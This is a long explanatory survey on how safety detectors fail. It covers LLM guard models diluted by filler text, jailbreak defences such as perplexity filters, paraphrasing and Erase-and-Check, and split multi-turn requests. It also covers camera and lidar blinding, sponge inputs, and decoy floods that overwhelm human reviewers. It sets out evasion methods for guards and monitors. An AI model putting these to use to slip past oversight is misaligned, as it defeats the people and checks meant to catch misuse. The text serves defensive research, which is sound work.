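When the filler was harmless, the unsafe logit's margin over the safe logit shrank in all six guards. In several guards, many margins fell below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". With copies instead, most guards' margins stayed steady or grew slightly.

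To check whether attention, margin and recall were connected, Chen and colleagues measured all three for each guard at each of the eight lengths, which gave 48 sets of values. All three fall as texts get longer, so they would be correlated even if none affected the others. The partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that length predicts, were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

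Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that lost attention causes missed detections. Other differences between the guards could also produce them. For instance, a guard trained on more data might both attend more to harmful passages and judge them better.

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by altering what the guard saw in texts of 8,192 words or more. When they hid everything except the harmful passage and the guard's standard instructions, recall rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they showed it an equal amount of random filler instead, the share of texts it flagged fell to 24.0 percent. The improvement therefore came from keeping the harmful passage, not from shortening the text. That the guard still flagged some texts also suggests that guards raise some alarms on long texts without relying on the harmful passage.

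In the other intervention, Chen and colleagues chose the 5 percent of attention heads that most consistently focused on harmful passages and multiplied the attention these heads gave to the passage. Multiplying it by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict.

However, an eightfold increase recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler recovered, even though it should have more than made up for a three- to fivefold loss. Filler probably also interferes in other ways, for instance by changing how the model processes the harmful passage before information from it reaches the last token.

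### Chunked detection and attention sharpening

Chen and colleagues propose two remedies that need no further training. Chunked detection runs the guard on segments of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if it flags any segment. Attention sharpening lowers the softmax temperature in selected attention heads. Developers need labelled harmful passages only to select the heads. They also need access to the model's internals, so they can't apply sharpening to a guard they reach only through an online service.

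The best segment length or temperature depends on the length of the text, so Chen and colleagues made a table of settings for each guard, covering prompts and answers of different lengths. One option was to leave the guard unchanged. Texts that the ordinary guard classifies as unsafe keep that label, and the remedies apply only to the rest.

They tested both methods on held-out texts from their own benchmark, on two collections of long attacks and on two collections of long model answers. The attack collections contain no safe texts, so the score there is recall. The other three use F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

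F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A guard with 80 percent precision and 50 percent recall has an F1 of 62 percent. The table shows the average gain across the five test sets, in percentage points.

| Guard model | Chunked detection | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.7 | +6.2 |
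| Qwen3Guard (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Mean | +21.8 | +12.6 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing from chunking because they already scored between 76 and 100 percent on these tests. YuFeng-XGuard's gain came mostly from fixing malformed outputs. On one attack collection, 88 percent of its original outputs were malformed and its recall was only 11 percent. Chunking raised that recall to 100 percent, which accounts for about 18 points of the model's 22.7-point gain.

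Chunked detection processed 1.4 times as many tokens as the ordinary guard for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. Sharpening processed between 1.5 and 1.8 times as many. The false positive rate on the main benchmark rose from 16.9 percent to 29.4 percent with chunking and to 21.9 percent with sharpening.

False-alarm rates were much higher than these averages when the segments were small. The six guards flagged 75 percent of harmless 32,768-word texts when the texts were split into 64-word segments, 35 percent with 512-word segments, and about 16 percent when given the same texts whole. Ordinary documents may cause even more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues had removed every filler passage that their screening models flagged.

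The F1 scores also overstate how good the trade would be in most services, because 58 percent of the samples in the main benchmark are unsafe. The published scores imply that chunking raised recall from roughly 54 to 84 percent. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, as in the opening example, chunking would catch about 30 more of them and raise about 1,235 more false alarms, or roughly 40 for each extra harmful message caught. Sharpening would catch about 17 more and add about 500 false alarms.

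Neither method faced an attacker who knew about it and could, for example, spread a request across several segments.

### Length caps and truncation

A cap on length limits dilution by restricting how much filler a sender can add, but it would have to be very low. The guards lost an average of 50 points in total, 29 of them by 4,096 words, so a cap at that length would prevent less than half of the decline.

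A length cap also doesn't stop short attacks. Texts in one of the attack collections used by Chen and colleagues average 26,000 words, so a 4,000-word cap would exclude most of that material. But the median length in the other collection is 3,502 words, so at least half of those attacks would fit under the cap. Some attacks on chatbots need only 20 extra tokens. An operator who set this cap would turn away many honest users with long contracts or reports and still need another way to detect short attacks.

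With truncation, the system accepts the whole document but gives the guard only part of it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with hidden text, the guards flagged 70 percent of unsafe texts when given only the harmful passage and 24 percent when given only filler, which gives an idea of how much truncation depends on keeping the right part. A sender can also put the request beyond the cut. Truncation protects against this only if the model that answers the user receives the same shortened text, since it then can't act on anything the guard didn't receive.

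### Perplexity filters

Some attacks add a string of apparent gibberish to a request. A computer search finds the string by trying many combinations of tokens until a chatbot complies. A perplexity filter looks for such strings by measuring how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · the sum of ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

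The average in this formula makes the filter vulnerable to dilution. Suppose that ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and that an attack adds 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1/8,000. The perplexity is about 66 if the whole prompt has 100 tokens, but only about 23 if it has 1,000. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring short stretches separately. Any window that lies entirely within the attack string still has a perplexity of 8,000.

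In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five small chatbots. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The ordinary filter caught at least 99 percent of the attacks, and a filter with ten-token windows caught all of them. But on average, the ordinary filter also flagged 6.3 percent of harmless instructions, and the windowed one flagged 8.9 percent. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject so many and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead.

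Harmless text can be improbable for trivial reasons. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that searched for strings with low perplexity. Almost all of its strings passed the ordinary filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one. When the search gave more weight to low perplexity, the strings stopped working as attacks. Shorter strings passed the windowed filter more often, at 32 percent for ten tokens and 17 percent for twenty.

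This result was better than most image defences achieve against adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues attributed it to the difficulty of searching through text, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and may need thousands of model runs to find one working string. They warned that better search methods could change this.

Attackers can evade a perplexity filter without a better search method if they write the request in fluent language. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that hand-written attacks tend to have low perplexity and harmless prompts fairly high perplexity, so the filter can rate harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent attack prompts from public sources, using six open language models and five thresholds. The filter flagged none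 of the resulting 3,000 records, including 346 in which the model gave a harmful answer. The records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different attacks would be, but they agree with the original designers' warning that the filter fails on prompts written by people.

### Paraphrasing, retokenisation and erasure

In paraphrasing, another language model rewords the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. This should preserve a fluent request but destroy a carefully chosen string of gibberish. Retokenisation keeps the characters but splits them into different tokens. A tokeniser normally builds common words by merging smaller pieces, so skipping some merges at random might turn "studying" into "study" and "ing". This can break an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens.

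The table gives the share of harmful requests that two chatbots answered in tests by Jain and colleagues. For retokenisation, the researchers skipped 40 percent of the merges.

| Condition | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Attack string, no defence | 79% | 96% |
| Attack string, paraphrasing | 5% | 33% |
| Attack string, retokenisation | 52% | 52% |
| No attack string, no defence | 5% | 31% |

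Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. It can't make a chatbot refuse requests that it would answer anyway, so Guanaco still answered a third of them. Another chatbot, Alpaca, answered 95 percent of plain harmful requests and 88 percent of paraphrased attacks.

Paraphrasing also made answers to harmless requests worse. Scores on a test of ordinary instructions fell by about 10 percent, and by 15 percent for Guanaco. Sometimes the paraphrasing model answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and the chatbot then thanked the user for the information. Retokenisation reduced quality less, but with it Vicuna answered 11 percent of harmful requests that had no attack string, up from 6 percent. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots learn to refuse normally tokenised requests, and that this doesn't fully carry over to unusual tokens.

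An attacker with full access to the model that paraphrases inputs can get around this defense. Jain and colleagues found an input that made one such model output a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected finding such an input to be much harder for an attacker who doesn't know which model or instructions the operator uses.

Another approach, Erase-and-Check, has a provable guarantee. It removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit *d*. A safety filter checks every version, and the system raises an alarm if any is flagged. If an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. The system therefore catches such attacks at least as often as the filter catches the requests alone. Like other OR rules, it also gives harmless prompts more chances to cause a false alarm.

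Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check and several other defences against their fluent prompts. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers. Four of the six models refused every prompt even with no defence, so the table lists the other two separately.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Random character swaps, majority vote | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
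| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Masking and refilling words, majority vote | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Paraphrasing, majority vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

None of the defences helped consistently. Paraphrasing keeps a prompt's meaning, which is the harmful part of a fluent attack. Erase-and-Check gave the same average result whether it erased up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt. Its certificate still holds, but it covers only harmful requests with text added at the end, and these prompts have no such removable part.

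Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make a model less safe, because Phi-4 gave harmful answers 14 points more often with character swaps. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because random variation between runs could explain part of the increase. Such variation probably explains why Gemma 4's rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 5 percent with the perplexity filter, since that filter raised no alarms and a filter can't make a model answer more requests. The researchers also did not correct their single-model tests for the number of comparisons.

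The success rates may also be too low, because Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to decide whether an answer was harmful, and it may have missed some harmful answers. People checked a subset of its decisions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same guard missed a third of unsafe samples even in 256-word texts, although it had different instructions.

The prompts in this audit were not written with any particular defence in mind, so attackers who adapt to a defence will probably do better. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of defences against instructions hidden in emails and other material that a model retrieves. Many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks.

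### Requests spread over a conversation

An attacker can also divide a request into several messages, each of which seems harmless. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor designed for this problem. It rereads the whole conversation after each of four turns and keeps a running total,

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i is positive if turn *i* looks more like an attack than like ordinary use and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. A series of slightly suspicious turns can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single turn would. With a threshold of 2, four turns that each add 0.5 are enough.

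Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a harmful answer, and the monitor flagged only 12 percent of these. It flagged 15 percent of the others. The individual turns looked so ordinary that they added little to the running total. The monitor's designers had reported a success rate of 93 percent on their own benchmark, where the separate steps were easier to recognise as suspicious. The original design did not specify how to combine evidence from different turns, so the poor result also reflects the rule and scorers that Pratap and colleagues chose.

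### Specialised guards and general models

Many of these failures occur because detectors respond more to a text's form than to the request it contains. General language models pick up more of the content, so an operator might ask one whether a prompt is harmful.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares specialised guards with general models. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 direct prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. In January and February 2025, the researchers tested commercial and open-source guards, including LLM Guard, Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo. They also gave general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 a one-sentence instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

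The general models did better overall than the specialised systems. The best specialised system, NeMo, itself works by giving instructions to a general model. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard recognised some elaborately disguised requests but missed every request written in a simple encoding. Several guards flagged familiar attack templates even when the request inside was for a hot chocolate recipe.

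The ranking depends partly on how BELLS combines its results. Detecting direct harmful requests and detecting disguised ones each count for a quarter of the score, and the false positive rate on harmless direct prompts counts for half. If a false positive rate of zero earns the full half, a detector that never raises an alarm scores 50 percent. The comparison also includes guards built to recognise attack techniques, whose makers may never have intended them to judge plain harmful questions. The researchers reply that a deployed filter has to handle both. They could not test large AI companies' internal monitoring systems, and stronger general models have since replaced the ones they tested.

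*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) is more favourable to some specialised guards. It concludes that Llama Guard is accurate and cheap enough for wide use, but that other filters flag too many harmless prompts. BELLS, however, ranks Llama Guard below every general model it tested on direct prompts. Both conclusions can be right, because a small guard may be accurate enough for its price and still be less accurate than a much larger model.

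A general model may help with a request even if it can recognise the request as harmful. The BELLS researchers asked models to classify prompts and also to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30 percent of prompts and Mistral Large on more than half, either answering prompts they had classified as harmful or refusing ones they had classified as benign. A separate classification step can therefore add protection even when the same model performs both tasks.

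That step can roughly double the computation. The BELLS researchers also tried a majority vote among three models, which raised the best detection rate from 90 to 94 percent. They used only 100 prompts, so the gain is at most four prompts.

Tests published in May 2026 found that general frontier models also miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts. BELLS consists of short prompts, so its ranking may not hold for documents of 30,000 words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, WildGuard was slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but 69 points worse at 32,768.

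## Tests that exhaust sensors, computing time and human reviewers

In the experiments described so far, the detectors received intact inputs and had time to process them, and researchers counted every alarm. In actual use, a bright light can blind the sensor, an input that is slow to process can use up the computing time, and too many false alarms can keep reviewers from reaching the true ones. A more accurate classifier can't recover what a blinded sensor missed or restart a stalled server, but it can help reviewers a great deal by raising fewer false alarms.

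### How bright light hides a scene

*Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) divides a sensor's response into three regions. Below a minimum input, the sensor does not respond. In the linear region, its output rises in proportion to the input. In the saturation region, the output levels off and barely reflects further changes in the input.

Suppose a camera records brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a sign and the wall behind it have brightnesses of 180 and 90. A light that adds 50 to both gives readings of 230 and 140, so the sign still stands out. A light that adds 400 would give 580 and 490, but the camera records both as 255. In that part of the image, a wall with a sign now looks the same as a bare wall. No later step can recover the difference from those pixels, by the data processing inequality.

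The camera can respond by lowering its sensitivity. At a quarter of the normal level, the sign and the wall read 145 and about 123, so the sign is visible again. But a pedestrian with a brightness of 4 and the road behind them with a brightness of 3 both round to 1, so the pedestrian disappears. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues warn in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* that headlights at night can hide pedestrians, signs and road edges in this way.

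### Tests on cameras

In 2015, Petit and colleagues tested a windscreen camera that warns drivers of collisions. They shone lamps at it from 0.5 to 2 metres away and measured the correlation between the distributions of pixel brightness with the lamp off and on. A correlation near 1 means the lamp changed the distribution little. In a dark room, a white lamp at full power lowered the correlation to 0.11 at half a metre and 0.32 at 2 metres. In a lit room, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.93, so the lamp had hardly any effect at 2 metres.

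A laser strongly affected the camera, which did not recover. In a demonstration, the researchers showed the camera a video of a road and simulated a speed of 130 km/h. When they turned the laser on, the system stopped detecting the vehicle ahead.

These tests took place indoors with a stationary camera. Light from an ordinary lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a lamp 50 metres away would have to be 625 times as bright to have the same effect as one 2 metres away. (Petit and colleagues call this growth exponential, but under the inverse-square law they cite, it is quadratic.) A laser beam spreads much less, but it is hard to keep aimed at the small camera lens of a moving car.

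High dynamic range (HDR) imaging reduces saturation by combining several exposures. In the example above, an exposure at a sixteenth of the normal sensitivity would record 36 and 31 instead of 255 and 255, while a normal exposure would keep the shadow detail. *SoK* (2024), a study of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes a test with a laser directly below a real stop sign, 10 metres from the camera. The object detector missed the sign without HDR but found it with HDR, with a score of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. The laser also made the detector label a building as a train, and HDR did not correct that error.

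*Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes attacks on HDR itself, using pulsed light against systems that combine exposures over time, with tests on an iPhone 16 Pro and a Raspberry Pi camera. Light that changes between exposures can affect some more than others, which makes them harder to combine correctly.

Cameras can also saturate without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) reports that the flashing lights of emergency vehicles disrupt car detection. The study attributes the worse performance at distances below 10 metres to the lights saturating much of the image.

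### Tests on lidar

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Each pulse travels to an object and back, so the distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time until the echo arrives. An echo from 100 metres away takes 667 nanoseconds.

Shin and colleagues shone lasers at a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar that scans in every direction. A weak laser produced many false points scattered over an angle of up to 20 degrees, and a strong one left the lidar completely blind in one sector. When the strong laser hit the curved glass cover at an angle, false points also appeared in other directions, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light. An attacker beside a car might therefore create false obstacles in front of it.

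Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called pulse fingerprinting, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested attacks on nine older and newer lidars and found an attack that can remove objects without matching the lidar's timing. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes it as a saturation attack that uses rapid pulses instead of constant light. The false returns overwhelm the real ones, so an object's points scatter at random.

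Earlier physical tests of lidar attacks were run from at most 15 metres away, on targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road with a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The equipment could aim at the car's lidar from 110 metres away, and the researchers used it to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane from the car.

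The table shows how often object detectors missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, counting each successful attack as a miss. The Hesai lidar has pulse fingerprinting, so the researchers used a stronger attack on it.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
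| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

On the Livox lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, without reaction time. On the Hesai lidar, the attack was just as effective beyond 40 metres. But between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50 percent success rate at that range is not evidence that the attack worked.

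A person drove the car in these high-speed tests. Sato and colleagues separately attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. Together, the two tests make a crash at higher speed plausible, but neither shows how a commercial robotaxi with other sensors and private safeguards would respond.

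### Filters, spare sensors and saturation alarms

A filter can keep near-infrared light out of a camera, but if the camera uses this light for night vision, the filter has to be removed after dark. Petit and colleagues also suggest lens materials that darken in intense light. Filtering by wavelength does not help a lidar, because an attacker's light can have the same wavelength as the echoes.

A lidar can instead accept light from a narrower range of directions. Shin and colleagues calculated that the VLP-16 needed a receiving angle of only 0.0048 degrees, but in one of their tests it accepted false pulses across about 2 degrees. A narrower angle would shrink the blinded sector but would also make the lidar less sensitive to real echoes.

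Extra sensors help most when the same light can't reach all of them. A narrow laser may blind only one of several cameras, but low sun can blind every forward-facing camera. Extra lidars may add little protection. Sato and colleagues explain that overlapping lidars interfere with one another, so only one probably covers each area. Researchers have also found attacks on cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, so combining different types of sensor makes an attack harder but not impossible.

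A saturation alarm can detect that a sensor is overwhelmed without recognising what the light has hidden. For a camera, software can count the pixels at their maximum value and raise an alarm if there are too many. This would catch the uniformly white image that feature squeezing and TriScore's consistency score miss. A lidar alarm could check for an abrupt change in the density of points, which jamming usually causes, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026). Researchers can also train an alarm on recorded attacks. For *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers blinded a test vehicle's depth camera with a laser and logged exactly when the light was on.

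Shin and colleagues agree that saturation is easy to detect, but they found no function on the VLP-16 that reported it. They add that an alarm can't restore the missing view. The car could ignore the blinded sector, slow down and pull over, but that might be dangerous on a crowded road, and an attacker who only wants to stop traffic would still succeed. The law may deter some attackers. *Lights, Camera, Attack* notes that deliberately blinding a vehicle's sensors is probably a crime in the United States, punishable by up to 20 years in prison under one federal statute.

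### Recovering a jammed lidar scene

Later processing can still help if the sensor recorded the evidence and another step discarded it. A jammed lidar's receiver often records the weak real echo alongside the attacker's pulses. The signal processor then picks a strong peak for each direction, usually one of the attacker's, and discards the rest. The remaining points are almost random, and ordinary noise filters can't reconstruct the objects from them.

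In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) use the full recording instead. Modern lidars fire several lasers at once and receive their echoes on separate channels. The attacker's light produces the same pattern on all channels, while real echoes differ because the lasers hit different objects. The researchers trained a neural network to find and remove the attacker's pulses.

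They tested it with a lidar they had developed with a manufacturer to output the full recording. Under attack, object detectors found almost no vehicles. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92 percent of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73 percent in driving tests. The network was trained only on simulated attacks, so these results are good evidence that the method can transfer to real ones. The driving tests involved speeds of up to 30.5 km/h and had no attack-free recordings of the same drives for comparison.

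Subtracting the average signal of all the channels worked much worse than the neural network. In simulations where several lasers fired at once, it recovered at most 46 percent of the points, while the network recovered 83 to 90 percent. The network processed 32 frames per second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving systems that run at 10 to 20 frames per second. But if the attacker's light kept every channel at its maximum for the whole recording, the network could not recover the real echoes, because they would leave no trace in the signal.

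### Inputs that use up computing time

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises two ways this can happen. Some hardware saves work by skipping zero activations, and a sponge example produces fewer of them. Inputs of the same size can also require very different amounts of computation.

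Removing zeros can add only a limited amount of work. If 60 percent of a network's activations are usually zero, hardware that skips zeros does 40 percent of the full work, so even an input that leaves no zeros can increase the work only 2.5 times. Hardware that doesn't skip zeros already does the full work on every input.

Language models can slow down much more, because their running time depends on the number of tokens they read and write. A translation model might write 30 tokens for an ordinary sentence, but an odd string of the same length could make it keep writing until it reaches a limit of 1,000. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the original sponge attacks increased energy use and running time about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attacker knew. In a test on a commercial translation service whose internals the attacker didn't know, one input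 raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Sponge examples are meant to leave the network's predicted label unchanged, so they wouldn't show up as a drop in accuracy.

Finding these inputs can take a long time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker without access to the model has to improve inputs by trial and error, and each trial gets slower as the inputs get more effective. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) used findings about images with uniform surfaces to develop a simpler method, which produced similarly effective attacks on image classifiers in a fraction of the time.

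An attacker who influences training may not need special inputs. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) trained models to use more energy on every input, which almost completely cancelled the benefit of hardware that skips zeros. They concluded that repairing such models may cost too much for most users.

For guard models, the risk depends partly on how they give their verdicts. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" writes one token for any input, but a guard that reasons first might write 200 tokens about an ordinary prompt and 4,000 about a confusing one. At 100 tokens per second, the ordinary prompt would take 2 seconds and the confusing one 40. Limiting prompt length would not prevent this, because a short puzzle can require long reasoning. The 30-fold slowdown comes from language models of 2020, so it is not a reliable estimate of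 how far an attacker could slow a current guard.

Object detectors first propose many candidate boxes, then remove duplicates by checking which boxes overlap. A simple method that compares every pair needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* boxes, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. An image that makes the detector propose far more boxes than usual can therefore delay the result, even if every extra box is later removed.

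Capping the number of boxes limits computing time, but false boxes can then displace real ones. Petit and colleagues describe the same problem for a lidar that can track at most 65 objects. An attacker who creates enough false objects could fill the tracker and prevent it from following real ones.

### Time limits and quotas

A small share of requests can take up much of a server's capacity if they are slow to check. Suppose a server checks one request at a time and normally takes 10 milliseconds for each. The table shows what happens if 1 percent of requests take longer.

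| Time for the costly 1 percent | Average time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds (no attack) | 10 ms | 100 |
| 300 milliseconds | 12.9 ms | 78 |
| 3 seconds | 39.9 ms | 25 |
| 3 seconds, stopped after 100 milliseconds | 10.9 ms | 92 |

The time limit restores most of the lost capacity, but the interrupted requests have no verdict, so the system must either allow them unchecked (fail open) or block them (fail closed). The limit also affects honest users. If 0.5 percent of ordinary requests need more than 100 milliseconds, a service with 10 million requests a day would block 50,000 of them or let them through unchecked.

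Quotas limit how much capacity one account can use. A quota of 60 requests per minute offers little protection if each request takes 3 seconds, because a single account could use 180 seconds of computing time per minute, enough to occupy three servers. A quota of 2 seconds of computing time per minute would prevent this, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could still use 2,000 seconds per minute, enough to occupy 33 servers. Quotas therefore work best when new accounts are expensive or hard to obtain.

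### Too many alarms for the reviewers

An operator could send the 50,000 unfinished checks to human reviewers, but that may just overload the reviewers instead. Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are for harmful messages.

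If reviewers can read 2,000 alarms a day and choose them at random, the expected number of true alarms they read is

2,000 · 95/(95 + 10,000),

or about 19. With 50,000 extra false alarms, this falls to about 3. The detector still has 95 percent recall, but the whole system now brings only 3 percent of harmful messages to a reviewer's attention. An attacker whose harmless decoys each have a 50 percent chance of raising an alarm would need 100,000 of them, or 1 percent of the service's usual traffic.

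When reviewers can't read every alarm, reducing false alarms helps more than increasing recall. Without the extra alarms, perfect recall would raise the number of true alarms read from 19 to only 20, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 37. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.01 percent and recall to 70 percent. The detector then raises about 1,070 alarms, so the reviewers can read them all and find 70 harmful messages, even though the detector misses more of them than before.

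These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful message they read. Alert fatigue, the tendency to examine alarms less carefully after many false ones, would make the results worse. At a minute per alarm, a reviewer in the original example reads a true alarm about every 1 hour 46 minutes. The extra false alarms raise that average to more than 10 hours, longer than a normal working day. If tired reviewers missed a third of the harmful messages they read, they would find about 2 instead of 3.

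Unread alarms also accumulate, by about 8,100 a day even without the extra false alarms. After a week, the team would take 28 days to reach a new alarm if it reviewed them in order. A service that holds suspicious messages until someone reviews them would then delay many harmless messages by four weeks.

### Ranking, deduplication and rate limits

Reviewers can find many more true alarms by reading the highest-scoring alarms first. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and those of harmful messages follow the same curve shifted up by 4.7 standard deviations, which matches the error rates in the example. The 2,000 highest-scoring alarms would then include 88 of the 95 true ones. The table shows how 50,000 decoys change the number of true alarms that reviewers read. In the last row, software merges near-copies into a single alarm, and the attacker made all the decoys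 from ten templates.

| Reading order | No decoys | Decoys score just above the threshold | Decoys score like harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest scores first | 88 | 88 | 4 |
| Highest scores first, near-copies merged | 88 | 88 | 88 |

Ranking alone works against weak decoys but almost completely fails if the decoys score as high as harmful messages. Merging near-copies solves that problem only if the attacker reuses the same text, and a language model could word each decoy differently. If the software then merges messages more broadly, it may group a harmful message with the decoys. A reviewer who reads one random message from a group of 5,000 decoys and one harmful message has a 1 in 5,001 chance of reading the harmful one.

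Rate limits can restrict how many alarms one account adds to the queue. With a limit of ten alarms per account per day, an attacker would need 5,000 accounts to add 50,000 alarms in a day. But if the system stops sending an account's alarms to reviewers after the tenth, the attacker can use up the limit with decoys and then send the harmful message. The operator can instead pause the account until someone has reviewed it, but this would also interrupt honest users who often set off false alarms, such as security researchers.

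## Evidence from deployed safeguards

Spam filters were among the first widely used detectors to face deliberate padding. A simple filter scored each word by how often it had appeared in past spam and legitimate mail, then added up the scores. Spammers could lower the total by adding innocent words. If ten suspicious words add 2 points each, forty innocent words worth −0.5 each bring the total back to zero. Malware authors could similarly pad a program with unused data. Operators responded by retraining their filters on newly reported messages and files, and by relying more on evidence that padding can't change, such as the sender's past behaviour.

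Companies that offer chatbots now receive prompts of up to a million tokens. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published studies of the safeguards they built for their own models. These studies draw on three kinds of evidence. Offline tests use stored examples with known labels. In red-teaming, people try to break the system, often for a reward. Live traffic shows what users send, but nobody has labelled it.

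### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to flag prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The training set had about 3,200 examples, none of them long. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

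They tested the probes offline on nine sets of prompts. Two contained ordinary coding requests, short in one set and long in the other. Two contained harmless questions and conversations about security, which resemble attacks. The other five contained attacks, including long prompts, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and known jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

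To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average,

weighted error = (the sum of w_i · e_i) / (the sum of w_i),

where e_i is the error rate on set *i* and w_i its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on an ordinary set therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they almost never want to block ordinary requests.

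The published test errors don't match these weights. They are 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also used as a detector, and 2.6 percent for the probe they selected. The separate error rates produce these totals if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the totals would be about 3.1 and 4.2 percent, and the probe would be further behind the language model.

### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

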